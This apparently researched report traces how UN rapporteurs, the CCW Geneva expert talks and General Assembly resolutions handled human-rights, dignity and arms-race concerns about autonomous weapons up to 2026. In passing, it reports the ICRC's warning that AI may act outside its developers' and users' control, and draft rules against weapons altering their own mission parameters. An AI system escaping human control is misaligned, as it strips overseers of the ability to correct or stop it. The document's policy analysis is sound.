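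His conclusions are broader than his summary. He warned that tireless machines might bring permanent, low-level war with no time for rebuilding, and he wanted to prevent both individual arbitrary deaths and "the devaluing of life on a wider scale".

### What the moratorium and the panel would have covered

The moratorium Heyns proposed in paragraph 113 would have suspended the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of the weapons. Someone who cared only about the victims could have settled for suspending use. Stopping transfers would also have slowed the spread of the weapons, and stopping testing and production would have held back an arms race, though he had said little about one. The moratorium would have applied even to an accurate weapon, at least until states agreed on a framework, and he put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted an exception.

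He left out research and development, although he listed them among the activities that weapons treaties can restrict. He had noted that the value of free scientific study discourages limits on research, and that the same robots have civilian uses. Laboratories could therefore have kept improving the software even if production had stopped.

The larger weakness was that each state would have declared its own moratorium and nobody would have inspected it, so a government afraid of a rival's robots would have had to take the rival's word. Heyns asked states to be more open about how they review new weapons, but acknowledged that those reviews depend on good faith.

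Heyns wanted the high-level panel to report within a year and to include experts in law, robotics, computer science, military operations, diplomacy, conflict management, ethics and philosophy. The panel would have taken stock of the technology, evaluated the "legal, ethical and policy issues", looked for gaps in existing law and proposed an international framework. This list of tasks did not include the balance between rival powers, though experts in military operations and diplomacy would almost certainly have discussed it. He also wanted a lasting international body to monitor the technology as it changed. The Council adopted neither the moratorium nor the panel.

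### Police and protesters

Eleven years passed before a rapporteur published another report wholly about autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) ends with a chronology of what UN bodies wrote in between, mostly a few paragraphs at a time. Heyns included four paragraphs on the subject in a report to the General Assembly in August 2014. They covered police work as well as war and repeated his call for human-rights and disarmament bodies to respond together.

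In February 2016 he and Maina Kiai, a Kenyan lawyer who was then special rapporteur on freedom of assembly, wrote a report on demonstrations. In paragraph 67 they called for a ban on autonomous weapons that require no meaningful human control, and said police should use remotely controlled force only "with the greatest caution". They also adopted the African Commission's three-month-old rule that officers must stay personally in control of each release of force.

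That September, Heyns addressed the subject for the last time as rapporteur, in nine paragraphs. He now wanted a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, which was more than he had asked for in 2013. Human Rights Watch summarises his reasons as life, dignity and the lack of accountability, a shorter list than he gave in 2013.

The rule on protests had some success. In its 2020 general comment on peaceful assembly, the UN Human Rights Committee wrote that fully autonomous weapons able to use lethal force "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly". Its 2018 comment on the right to life had left states free to use such weapons if they could show that the use was lawful. Michelle Bachelet, then UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, also repeated the rule on protests in 2020 and extended it to "less-lethal" force.

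The fear for one victim and the fear of mass repression are also most closely linked at protests, because a government can intimidate people without shooting any of them. Human Rights Watch quotes Asaro's argument that the mere threat of automated violence could keep tyrants in power, much as fear of the army does now. An accurate machine would shoot fewer protesters, but much of the fear would remain, because someone deciding whether to join a march cannot know the machine's instructions or whether the government changed them overnight.

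### Borders, race and disability

Other rapporteurs addressed autonomous weapons where they affected their own subjects. In 2020 E. Tendayi Achiume, the special rapporteur on racism, urged states to combat the weapons' unequal effect on refugees, migrants, asylum seekers and stateless people, including when they are placed on national borders. In *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, Bonnie Docherty predicted that the weapons' use would extend to border control. Arms controllers have little reason to worry about a sentry gun on a border, like those Alston had described at Gaza, because it cannot be used to invade another country. It matters to Achiume because the people who approach it are often poor, undocumented and from a few particular countries.

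Human Rights Watch collected evidence that machines would make more mistakes about some people than about others. In one study of three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, the error rate for light-skinned men was at most 0.8 per cent. For darker-skinned women it was over 20 per cent with one program and over 34 per cent with the other two. Software trained on military records could learn to classify young men as fighters, and a weapon might mistake a metal cane for a gun. In another test, an AI model would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair because it predicted that the chair would move forwards. With more data, the model became more confident in this error.

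These were tests of general software, and nobody has comparable figures for weapons. An accurate machine would make none of these mistakes, so better engineering would remove this form of the discrimination argument. Thompson Chengeta's version would remain, because he expects the main users to be states that already use lethal force disproportionately against people of colour and Muslim communities. Those states would still decide where to send a machine that followed the rules perfectly.

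Gerard Quinn, the special rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities, also worried about misidentification, but his 2021 report to the General Assembly considered harms beyond the attack itself. He wrote that autonomous weapons would make war much harder for disabled people by destroying essential services and support systems and driving people from their homes. This argument concerns the conduct of a whole war, and it would apply even if the weapons targeted only infrastructure, such as power stations.

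Morris Tidball-Binz, a successor of Heyns, finally wrote a full report in April 2024. He discussed the spread of the weapons to armed groups as well as life, dignity and accountability. Human Rights Watch's summary presents the spread of the weapons and their use by police as factors that can worsen the human-rights problems, whereas Heyns in 2013 had also treated the spread as a matter of war and security between states. Tidball-Binz asked for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people. He also asked states to pledge voluntarily not to use autonomous weapons at home, which would cover police use. Amnesty International told the UN Secretary-General that much of the debate at the time still centred on the military.

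### The Human Rights Council tries again

The UN Human Rights Council adopted resolution 51/22 on 7 October 2022, according to its Advisory Committee, a body of experts that does research for the Council. Austria, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Panama, Peru and Uruguay, none of which then had a seat on the Council, had tabled the draft a week earlier. The draft, the Council's *Human rights implications of new and emerging technologies in the military domain* (2022), refers to technologies, "especially certain forms of automated decision-making", but does not contain the words "autonomous weapons".

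They did put both concerns into the preamble. They stressed "the importance of human decision-making over the use of force", which they derived from dignity, and recognised the risk that armed groups would acquire and misuse the technologies. They also mentioned biased data and unpredictable outcomes. They recalled that peace, security and human rights are interlinked, but drew no conclusions from this about arms races or escalation. In the operative part, they asked the Advisory Committee for a study within three years, whereas Heyns had wanted his panel to report within one. They told the Committee to take account of continuing discussions about the law that applies, and asked nothing of states.

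The Advisory Committee's study (2025) followed in July 2025, after a questionnaire that drew 22 replies. It covers neuroscience, biotechnology and nanotechnology as well as weapons. In paragraph 7 the Committee described an imbalance of power between countries that develop military technology and countries that experience its use. It said that countries of the Global South often have no part in developing or managing the technology, although it may affect their people disproportionately. In paragraph 24 the Committee added that the energy these systems consume and the nickel, cobalt and graphite that go into them threaten the right to a healthy environment.

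In paragraphs 25 to 28, on autonomous weapons, the Committee listed dignity, human control, transparency, life, remedy and privacy, along with the usual problems under IHL and the dispute over the Martens clause. It found agreement that humans must keep control over these weapons, but no specific international rules to ensure this. The paragraphs do not mention rivalry between armed powers.

When the Committee presented the study that September, India's delegate took note of it and reminded the Council that India had already expressed concerns about the topic (Permanent Mission of India, *Statement by India under Agenda Item 5*, 2025). The objection that such matters belong elsewhere dates to the debate of May 2013, when Britain and the United States raised it.

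### Human Rights Watch in 2025 and 2026

Docherty's *A Hazard to Human Rights* covers the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and a remedy, and the principles of dignity and non-discrimination. She acknowledged that the problem can be framed in other ways and that the weapons also pose ethical, security and other threats, but she did not develop the security threats. The report contains no argument about arms races, which she had treated in 2014 as a separate reason for a ban.

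Docherty's chapter on privacy makes a new argument, that more accurate weapons could mean worse surveillance. To tell people apart reliably, a system needs a great deal of data about them, and she expected governments to gather it by mass surveillance, often without consent. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* adds that anyone's personal data could be used to train a lethal algorithm without their knowledge. Correcting the errors that affect darker-skinned women or wheelchair users might mean watching those groups more closely.

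The argument applies to weapons that recognise people, and hardly at all to those that look for objects, as the Zaporizhzhia drone reportedly did. Docherty also has to show that the surveillance serves no legitimate aim, since human rights law allows some intrusion to protect security or save lives. She argues this partly on the grounds that the weapons violate other rights. If an accurate machine did save lives, that part of her case would fail, and she would have to rely on the claim that collecting data on everyone is disproportionate whatever the benefit.

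The organisation did raise the larger dangers outside this report. When Human Rights Watch (2024) argued for taking the issue to the General Assembly, it listed proliferation and global and regional stability, alongside ethics and human rights law, as concerns that earlier talks had overlooked. It left it to another forum to connect the arms control concerns with the human rights ones.

By the autumn of 2026 Human Rights Watch was asking for less. Its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) records that Docherty, speaking to the Geneva experts on 1 September, urged states to adopt the draft text as it stood or strengthen it. She wanted a ban on weapons that target people and references to human rights law, but said that these "can wait for negotiations". On 12 November, days before the conference that would decide what came next,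 Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) opened with a warning that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed to rapidly advancing military technologies". Military lawyers could understand that warning, as could readers who had never heard of the right to life.

### What dropped out

The table covers the three questions from the start for each document: which concern it raises, whether its reasons would still hold if the machine were accurate, and what it calls on states to do. None of the documents binds a state.

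| Document | Concerns | Reasons hold for an accurate machine? | Request to states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heyns, 2013 | Delegation; easier wars, spread, hacking, repression; arms race in one sentence | Mostly | Suspend testing, production, transfer and use |
| Heyns, August 2014 | Life and dignity, in policing and war | Dignity only | Use rights and disarmament bodies together |
| Kiai and Heyns, February 2016 | Machine force against protesters | Yes, for the rule of personal control | Prohibit weapons that need no human control |
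| Heyns, September 2016 | Life, dignity, accountability | Dignity, and part of accountability | Ban weapons without human control of targeting |
| Draft of resolution 51/22, 2022 | Human decisions; spread to armed groups; bias | Except bias and unpredictability | Nothing; it commissions a study |
| Tidball-Binz, 2024 | Life, dignity, accountability; spread; police use | Dignity and spread | Ban weapons that target people; pledge no domestic use |
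| Advisory Committee, 2025, paragraphs 7–28 | Human control, bias, unequal power between states | Control and unequal power | Assess the technology against existing law |
| Human Rights Watch, 2025 | Four rights, two principles; security in passing | Dignity, and part of privacy | Negotiate a treaty |
| Human Rights Watch, November 2026 | Harm to civilians | Mostly not | Act at the conference; agree a treaty |

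After 2013 the requests moved from a pause to a ban and a treaty, but the range of dangers behind them narrowed. The chronology's summaries of the later rapporteurs' reports include only one danger from the arms controllers' list, the spread of the weapons to armed groups. Even Heyns's long report left out nuclear stability, swarms and any scenario of mass killing.

Part of the explanation is how the UN divides its work. A rapporteur on racism or disability has a few thousand words a year and a particular group of people to protect, and there is no rapporteur on accidental war. So the UN heard about wheelchairs and border posts, which the arms controllers' statements of 2009 and 2010 do not mention, but once Heyns stopped writing about escalation and easier wars, no other office was likely to take up those subjects.

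The rapporteurs could have raised the danger of mass killing in the language of human rights, as the Human Rights Committee had when it condemned nuclear weapons for destroying life on a catastrophic scale. But that danger is clear from a single nuclear bomb, while one autonomous weapon may kill no more people than a rifle does. Autonomous weapons threaten life on that scale only when somebody can launch 100,000 of them. The rapporteurs asked who controlled each use of force and whom it hit, so they had little occasion to ask how many such weapons a state should own.

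## What remained of the rights argument in the Geneva weapons talks?

Human rights were on the programme of the Geneva talks from the start. Christof Heyns spoke at the first expert meeting in May 2014, and the third, in April 2016, had a session on human rights and ethics. At the end of the third meeting, the experts agreed on a list of subjects for the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that would take over from them. The list included compliance with human rights law where it applied, moral questions, the risk of an arms race, regional and global stability, the danger that states would go to war more readily, and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. The experts also called the issue of delegating lethal force critically important. The agreed document thus covered both the delegation concern and most of the large-scale dangers, but it committed states only to discussing them.

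The list never lapsed. When states told the GGE to meet for ten days in 2018, they asked it to work consistently with the document that contains the list, according to that year's United Nations report. Their 2023 mandate, still quoted in United Nations (2025), refers to the same document, so the rules still allowed delegates to discuss arms races in 2025. But the group could adopt a text only by consensus, and every text it agreed on was narrower than the list.

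### A phrase that suited everyone

In April 2013 the British government promised that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36, the British group that was first to call publicly for a ban, objected that the promise meant little until ministers explained what kind of control they meant, and it asked for "meaningful human control" over each individual attack. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes spelled out the idea in a paper for the group before the 2016 expert meeting. Someone who presses a button whenever a computer prompts her is in control only in a trivial sense. They thought that real control required predictable, reliable and transparent technology, a user who knows about the target and its surroundings, a chance for someone to intervene, and a person who is accountable for the result.

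Several governments had taken up the phrase "meaningful human control" by the first expert meeting, and the African Commission and Heyns adopted it soon afterwards. People with different objections could all support it. A military lawyer could see it as a safeguard against hitting the wrong target, while Heyns could take it to mean that a person would decide on each death. A diplomat whose government would never support a ban could still support control. The ICRC, which held its own expert meeting on the subject in March 2016, wanted limits on autonomy for both legal and ethical reasons, so that armed forces could obey international humanitarian law (IHL) and the weapons would stay within what the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience allow.

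The United States preferred the words of its 2012 directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", to the term "human control". An officer can exercise judgment by deciding where to mount a gun and which target profile to load, and then leave, whereas control suggests that she can still intervene afterwards.

### Eleven principles

At its first session, in November 2017, the GGE concluded that IHL applies fully to these weapons and that states remain responsible for deploying them, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*. States then expanded these conclusions into eleven guiding principles, which the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) endorsed in November 2019.

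Most of the principles concern law and responsibility. People remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines, and states must review whether a new weapon would be lawful. The last principle, added in 2019, says that "human-machine interaction" may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life and should ensure compliance with "applicable international law, in particular IHL". It mentions interaction instead of the control the campaign had demanded, and it omits the ICRC's ethical reason for control. Ethics remained in an introductory line, where states agreed that "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide their work along with international law.

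None of the principles mentions human rights law by name, though "applicable international law" could include it. None mentions arms races, stability or the ease of going to war either. Under one principle, however, states developing such weapons should consider hacking, proliferation and the risk that terrorists will acquire them. On paper this covered more of the large-scale dangers than some of the rapporteurs' later reports did.

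Progress then stalled. In 2021 India and Cuba in particular objected to most of a draft report, and the Belgian chair could publish the material only as a summary under his own responsibility, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The 2023 report went further. States agreed that nobody may use weapons of this kind that cannot comply with IHL, and that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. They also agreed that "control" was needed to uphold the law, but left out the word "human".

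### The rolling text, clause by clause

The 2023 mandate asked the group for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so that states wanting a treaty and states wanting voluntary guidelines could work on the same draft. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, put forward a first rolling text in 2024 and issued revisions in March, May and September 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes the revisions and a background paper on human control. To describe the human role, he combined one side's "judgement" with the other's "control" in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The adjective let how much was required vary with the situation. Delegations spent part of the September 2025 session arguing about what the phrase meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental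 Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

The 18 December 2025 version of the text, which the GGE on LAWS had provisionally accepted as a basis for further work, has five parts. Part I characterises the weapons, and includes a system even if a human operator has set its target parameters, or if a user could use it only to injure people or damage objects. The gun at the south checkpoint, which fires on anyone who matches an officer's target profile, falls well within this characterisation.

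Part II restates existing law. The parties to a conflict do not have an unlimited choice of weapons, and IHL applies whatever the technology and binds states and people, not machines. The last paragraph is the Martens clause, which the drafters adapted from the CCW's preamble. It is the closest the text comes to a moral standard for the weapons, but no rule elsewhere in the text depends on it.

Part III contains the prohibitions. It forbids:

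- using weapons of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or any that cannot comply with IHL for another reason
- using a weapon whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires
- attacking civilians or civilian objects

These acts are already illegal with any weapon, so a state that obeys the law would give up nothing. Another paragraph covers the stages before use and tells states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer systems that cannot comply with IHL.

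Human judgement and control come next. The text calls them "needed to ensure" that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law, in particular IHL. States should achieve this through five measures:

- **Command:** a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and "due regard for ethical considerations"
- **Scale:** restrictions on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a system can undertake by itself
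- **Mission:** no significant change by the system to its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning while it operates
- **Shutdown:** timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself
- **Place and target:** a defined perimeter, and use against military objects only

Part IV recommends legal reviews, realistic testing, training and steps against bias, including people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Under Part V, on responsibility, states must ensure that individuals can be held to account, and must have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may involve IHL violations.

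These five parts do not mention human rights law or dignity, and they mention ethics only in the measure on command. Traces of several rights arguments remain, but they are not labelled as such. The clause on bias partly answers the objection that the weapons would treat disabled people and people of colour worse, although it mentions neither group. The duty to investigate resembles part of the right to a remedy, but the investigation is internal to the state, and the victim's family has no right to its findings or to compensation.

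The text does not ban targeting people, but the last of its five measures comes close. It says states "should" limit targets to military objects, such as tanks and radars. A fighter is not a military object, so a government that followed the recommendation would not put an autonomous gun at the south checkpoint. But the measure is only a recommendation, and its stated purpose is to reduce harm to civilians, a reason that would no longer apply if the machine were accurate.

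### Who wanted more than the law of war

By the time the group's last week of meetings began on 31 August 2026, most of the states that might have asked for rights language had decided to protect the existing text instead. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that in September 2025 Brazil read out a statement for 42 states calling the text a "sufficient basis for negotiations". The number of supporting states passed 70 during the March 2026 session, when a group of African states joined, according to WILPF, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom.

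In the transcript of the opening day, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Brazil, now speaking for 39 parties, praised "the centrality of the human element" and asked for no addition on rights. Algeria, speaking for the African group, wanted decisions on force to remain subject to "meaningful human involvement" and did not want the text to hold back the technology that states needed for their defence.

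The Holy See and Sri Lanka asked for more. The Holy See did not want to judge the weapons "solely through the lens" of compliance with IHL. Its representative cited Pope Leo XIV's view that no calculation can replace moral judgement, which involves conscience and the recognition of another person. He asked for a ban on systems that target human beings or that can be expected to kill civilians incidentally. Sri Lanka wanted an unconditional ban on anti-personnel systems to prevent "digital dehumanization". Both made the dignity argument without using the language of human rights law.

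The clearest requests to name human rights law came from observers, who cannot block a text. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the group on 1 September that she welcomed the phrase "applicable international law, in particular IHL" because it also covered human rights law, though she was willing to leave explicit references to that law for later.

The ICRC, which had kept human rights law out of its legal position paper in March, now used it. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it warned of a risk that police and other security forces would use anti-personnel systems if anyone developed them. Such use would probably be incompatible with the human-rights rules on necessity, last resort and proportionality. The ICRC added that states and armed groups might acquire, modify or misuse the weapons, and that criminals and terrorists might use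 them. By this argument, a ban on targeting people would protect a person at a checkpoint and also limit the spread of the weapons. No one in the final round came closer to joining the two concerns, but the argument depended on the text including that ban.

The states that resisted did not need to attack human rights law. Britain told the group that everyone agreed on "the importance and primacy of international humanitarian law", and that the CCW was the right forum because it anchored the discussion in the law of armed conflict. Later that week, Portugal reminded delegates that they were "not codifying or developing new international law". Russia saw no convincing argument for any new restriction. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that Russia added, at a preparatory meeting the following week, that the weapons could make war less harmful.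 Russia accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance with international humanitarian law but wanted each state to choose its own methods.

At the opening of the session, Russia had also said it would accept the participation of non-governmental groups only as long as none of them politicised the work or accused a state party of anything. This severely constrains human-rights organisations, since much of their normal work is naming those responsible for abuses.

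### What the experts adopted on 4 September

The group adopted its report by consensus on the last evening. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an article by the lawyer Aurel Sari, calls this a significant diplomatic breakthrough, and the chair called it a monumental result. No earlier session had agreed on a set of elements for an instrument. Several of the elements had become weaker since December:

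| Subject | Text of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Law that control serves | International law, in particular IHL | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Making, stockpiling or transferring unlawful systems | States "shall refrain" | Deleted |
| Weapons with unpredictable effects | Use prohibited | No specific prohibition |
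| Use against military objects only | Recommended | Deleted |
| Limits on targets, scale, duration and area | Recommended | Kept |
| Deactivation | Recommended | Kept, as far as feasible |
| Targeting people | No ban | No ban |

The change to the first row affects what "control" can mean. Docherty had urged the group to attach the word "human" to both "control" and "judgement". Britain said it preferred the other order because the person exercises judgement, while states put measures of control over their systems. On that view, control can be a property of the equipment, such as a timer or a geographical limit, and nobody need be watching when the weapon fires. A United Nations transcript shows that, a few hours before adoption, Türkiye recorded its understanding that "control and human judgement" created no legal standard beyond existing IHL and did not require constant direct control.

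The second row matters more for the rights argument. According to that day's United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates on 3 September that he had brought the paragraph on lawful use into line with the preamble of the CCW, which every party had already accepted, and had then matched the paragraph on control to it. When he presented the adopted report a week later, he described control as ensuring compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", a phrase from that preamble. The formula Docherty had welcomed on 1 September was gone within days. Human rights law also applies in armed conflict, so a lawyer can still read the new wording as including it for a killing in war, but not for the use of a police robot.

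He gave a different reason for deleting the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. Some delegations would not accept "shall", because it sounded like a treaty, and "should" would have weakened duties that states already had. He suggested that future negotiations might take up the subject. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia, which had wanted the text to cover the transfer of autonomous systems and their diversion to other users, said these issues needed more work. The 2019 principles still included a clause on proliferation, but the new elements did not address the spread of the weapons.

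The recommendation on military objects had been removed by July. The ICRC asked the group to restore it in a stricter form, limited to objects that are military by nature. A tank will still be a military object when the weapon reaches it, but a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may have returned to its normal route. The ICRC also proposed a ban on systems triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. The group accepted neither proposal.

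Other changes concerned which systems are covered. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one capable of engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life. It excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the time. The chair stated for the record that a system's capability counts, whatever its designer intended. A commander who picks out a particular formation has chosen a specific group of targets, but giving the weapon a category and letting it find examples doesn't count as choosing. The gun at the south checkpoint and a drone sent to look for propane tanks are therefore still covered. Sari thinks the wording may also cover sensors and software that only happen to feed data to a weapon, because components no longer have to be "functionally integrated". Lawyers might then have to review equipment that nobody had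 thought of as a weapon.

One part of the original idea of meaningful control fared better. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, participants in the chair's January 2026 consultation with observers complained that earlier wording on predictability, reliability and traceability was missing. The July draft restored these requirements and added explainability, so it included most of what Roff and Moyes had asked of the technology ten years earlier. Some delegations objected that the terms had no agreed meaning in IHL, and the chair kept them but added a clarification. He later described the measures as resting on a requirement that people can understand how the weapons will be used and what effects to expect.

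Austria told the other parties that the outcome was well below its expectations and complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concludes that the report does not fully reflect the progress made but is enough to start negotiations.

### The November mandate

The parties met for their Seventh Review Conference on 16 November. Four proposals show how far apart they were:

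- **Seven states**, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year.
- **The committee chair**, Peru's ambassador Elmer Schialer, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.
- **The non-aligned states** and others called for urgent work on a legally binding instrument.
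- **The United States** proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report in 2031. It argued that guidelines are easier to update, that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

The conference overran its Friday deadline and reached a decision on Saturday 21 November. Russia had refused the word "negotiate". 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the adopted final document, describes the outcome. The GGE is to elaborate, by consensus, an instrument whose nature the mandate leaves open. The instrument is to specify the principles and requirements of IHL that apply to lethal autonomous weapon systems, and how states should implement them. As part of this work, the group will consider how existing IHL applies, which measures would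 help states follow it, and whether IHL needs codifying and developing. The news report mentions no other body of law in describing the group's task.

The instrument's legal form is still undecided. The group's report, due in 2028, must make a recommendation on it, including whether the parties should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. The group will meet for ten days a year, beginning on 1 March 2027. The conference endorsed the September elements, so the group will start from them.

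The verb "elaborate" is not new, since states had already told the group to elaborate "possible measures" in the 2021 decision that governs United Nations (2022). But the group had been collecting elements of an instrument since 2023, and now it must write the instrument itself. That is a real step, although states that oppose any treaty can take part without contradicting their position.

Most governments wanted a binding agreement, but states that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report. The final document does not identify who blocked what, but it shows that states could not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure for the conference and dropped the preamble to its final declaration. In KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*,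 Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" while allowing that the glass might be half empty. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and argued that there were signs AI could act outside the control of its developers and users.

### The forum or the veto

The simplest explanation for the missing rights language is the forum. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2025 that states had approached the subject mainly through IHL because the talks took place in the CCW. That treaty exists to restrict weapons of war, every mandate placed the group's work within the treaty's objectives and purposes, and in the final week wording from its preamble replaced "applicable international law". The forum almost fully explains the lack of rights language on policing, since states could hardly have put rules for police robots into a protocol on armed conflict, however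 sympathetic they were.

The forum is a weaker explanation for the loss of human rights law in war, where that law applies and the 2016 experts had put it on their list. It also doesn't explain the other losses of 2026. The group lost a ban on stockpiling unlawful weapons, which is ordinary material for a disarmament treaty; the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers forbids their transfer. It also lost rules on unpredictable effects and on military objects, which belong to IHL by any definition. The forum accounts for the missing vocabulary, but the consensus rule better explains the loss of substance, because it let a few governments remove whatever would have restricted them.

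A more hopeful reading is that the control rules served the same purpose as the rights argument without mentioning rights, especially against the dangers that the rapporteurs had neglected. Limits on scale and on the number of engagements would stop a general from releasing a swarm over a province for a month. The rules on mission parameters and shutdown address machines acting outside human control more directly than any human-rights report had done. Through these technical rules, campaigners who had been asking who decided on each attack came to ask how many attacks there could be.

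However, these limits apply to operations, not arsenals. A government with 100,000 drones could send them out a hundred at a time, each group with its own area, time limit and commander, and still follow every measure in the report. The measures are also recommendations, which each state would apply as far as it thought IHL required.

The control rules protect the man at the south checkpoint least. In 2016 the ICRC argued for human control on grounds of both law and conscience, but the September report justifies it only on legal grounds. If the gun is accurate, an officer who loaded its profile, set its hours and kept a switch to turn it off has done everything the report recommends, and nobody has to decide whether to shoot the man. The one recommendation that would have kept the gun away from him was dropped between December and July.

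The rights argument could still return to the talks, because the November mandate allows the group to consider whether international humanitarian law needs developing. A ban on targeting people would be one such development, but every party would have to agree to it by 2028, including those that see no need for any new rule.

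## Did the UN General Assembly keep more of the concern?

A single government can vote against a draft in the General Assembly but cannot block it. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons had already seen how useful this could be in 2013. That March, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Within a week, its backers took the same text to the Assembly and won by a large majority.

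States waited longer on autonomous weapons. In October 2022, after eight years of talks in Geneva, 70 of them delivered the first joint statement on these weapons at the Assembly. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, contrasted this with the Geneva talks, which had failed to deliver results. The Assembly was also open to more governments, since over 60 UN members do not belong to the CCW and have no vote in its Geneva talks. It can discuss almost anything, so nobody could rule out a subject because it concerned the police or the balance between rival powers.

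According to a United Nations account of the 2023 First Committee meeting, Russia said the sponsors of the first draft resolution were trying to undermine what states had built under the CCW. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* (2023) records that the United States voted for the draft but opposed a parallel process. Austria, which led the sponsors, had prepared for this objection. In its resolutions, the Assembly has praised the Geneva experts and asked states to work mainly through them.

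### Four resolutions

Draft resolutions on weapons go to a vote in the First Committee and then in the full Assembly. The committee figures below come from the campaign's notices, beginning with Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). The full Assembly figures come from UN records.

| Resolution | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly (for–against–abstaining) |
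|---|---|---|
| 78/241, December 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 79/62, December 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 80/57, December 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |

In October 2026 the committee adopted a fourth resolution with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Small changes from year to year mean little, because they depend partly on how many delegations are in the room. In 2023, for example, ten fewer states voted in the full Assembly than in the committee.

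The UN General Assembly's Resolution 78/241, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), begins with a sentence that human-rights organisations had failed to get in Geneva. The Assembly affirmed that international law, including "international human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons systems". It did not add the qualifier "where applicable", and it left out the word "lethal", which is in the resolution's title. On its face, the sentence therefore covers a police robot firing rubber bullets at a crowd as well as a gun at a military checkpoint.

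The Assembly also mentioned concerns from "humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical perspectives". In the next paragraph it expressed concern about global security and regional and international stability, citing "an emerging arms race, lowering the threshold for conflict and proliferation", including to armed groups, which the UN calls non-State actors. Most of the dangers that Noel Sharkey and the arms controllers had warned about before the campaign began therefore appeared in one sentence of a resolution that 152 states voted for. The summary of Heyns's 2013 report had mentioned none of these dangers.

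The Assembly did not mention dignity or the right to life, or object to a machine deciding that a person dies. The nearest it came was the word "ethical" and a request for views on "the role of humans in the use of force". Egypt's delegate did raise the objection, saying after the committee's vote that an algorithm must not have full control over decisions to kill. The sponsors did acknowledge the opposing argument that new technologies might "help to better protect civilians" in some circumstances.

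A year later, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (resolution 79/62, 2024) added international criminal law to the list of applicable law. It also expanded the list of dangers to include miscalculations, the escalation of conflicts, the worsening of existing wars and humanitarian crises, and the spread of the weapons to "unauthorized recipients". Miscalculation and escalation come close to the arms controllers' fear of rival machines reacting to each other.

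Resolution 79/62 also contains the only prohibition in either text. The Assembly reaffirmed that any weapon that cannot be used in compliance with IHL "must not be used". That was already the law, and an accurate machine would pass the test. The Assembly had just affirmed that human rights law applies too, but it did not extend the prohibition to weapons that cannot comply with that law, which would have resembled the Human Rights Committee's 2018 condition. Its reasons for keeping humans involved were responsibility, accountability and compliance with international law, much the same reasons the Geneva experts gave in 2026.

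The votes on this resolution suggest that the arms race was real. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre lists 15 states that abstained, including China, India, Israel and Türkiye, but also Ukraine and five NATO members on the alliance's eastern side: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania. The last six have reason to fear a larger neighbour that is developing autonomous weapons, which may make them reluctant to support limits on their own autonomous weapons.

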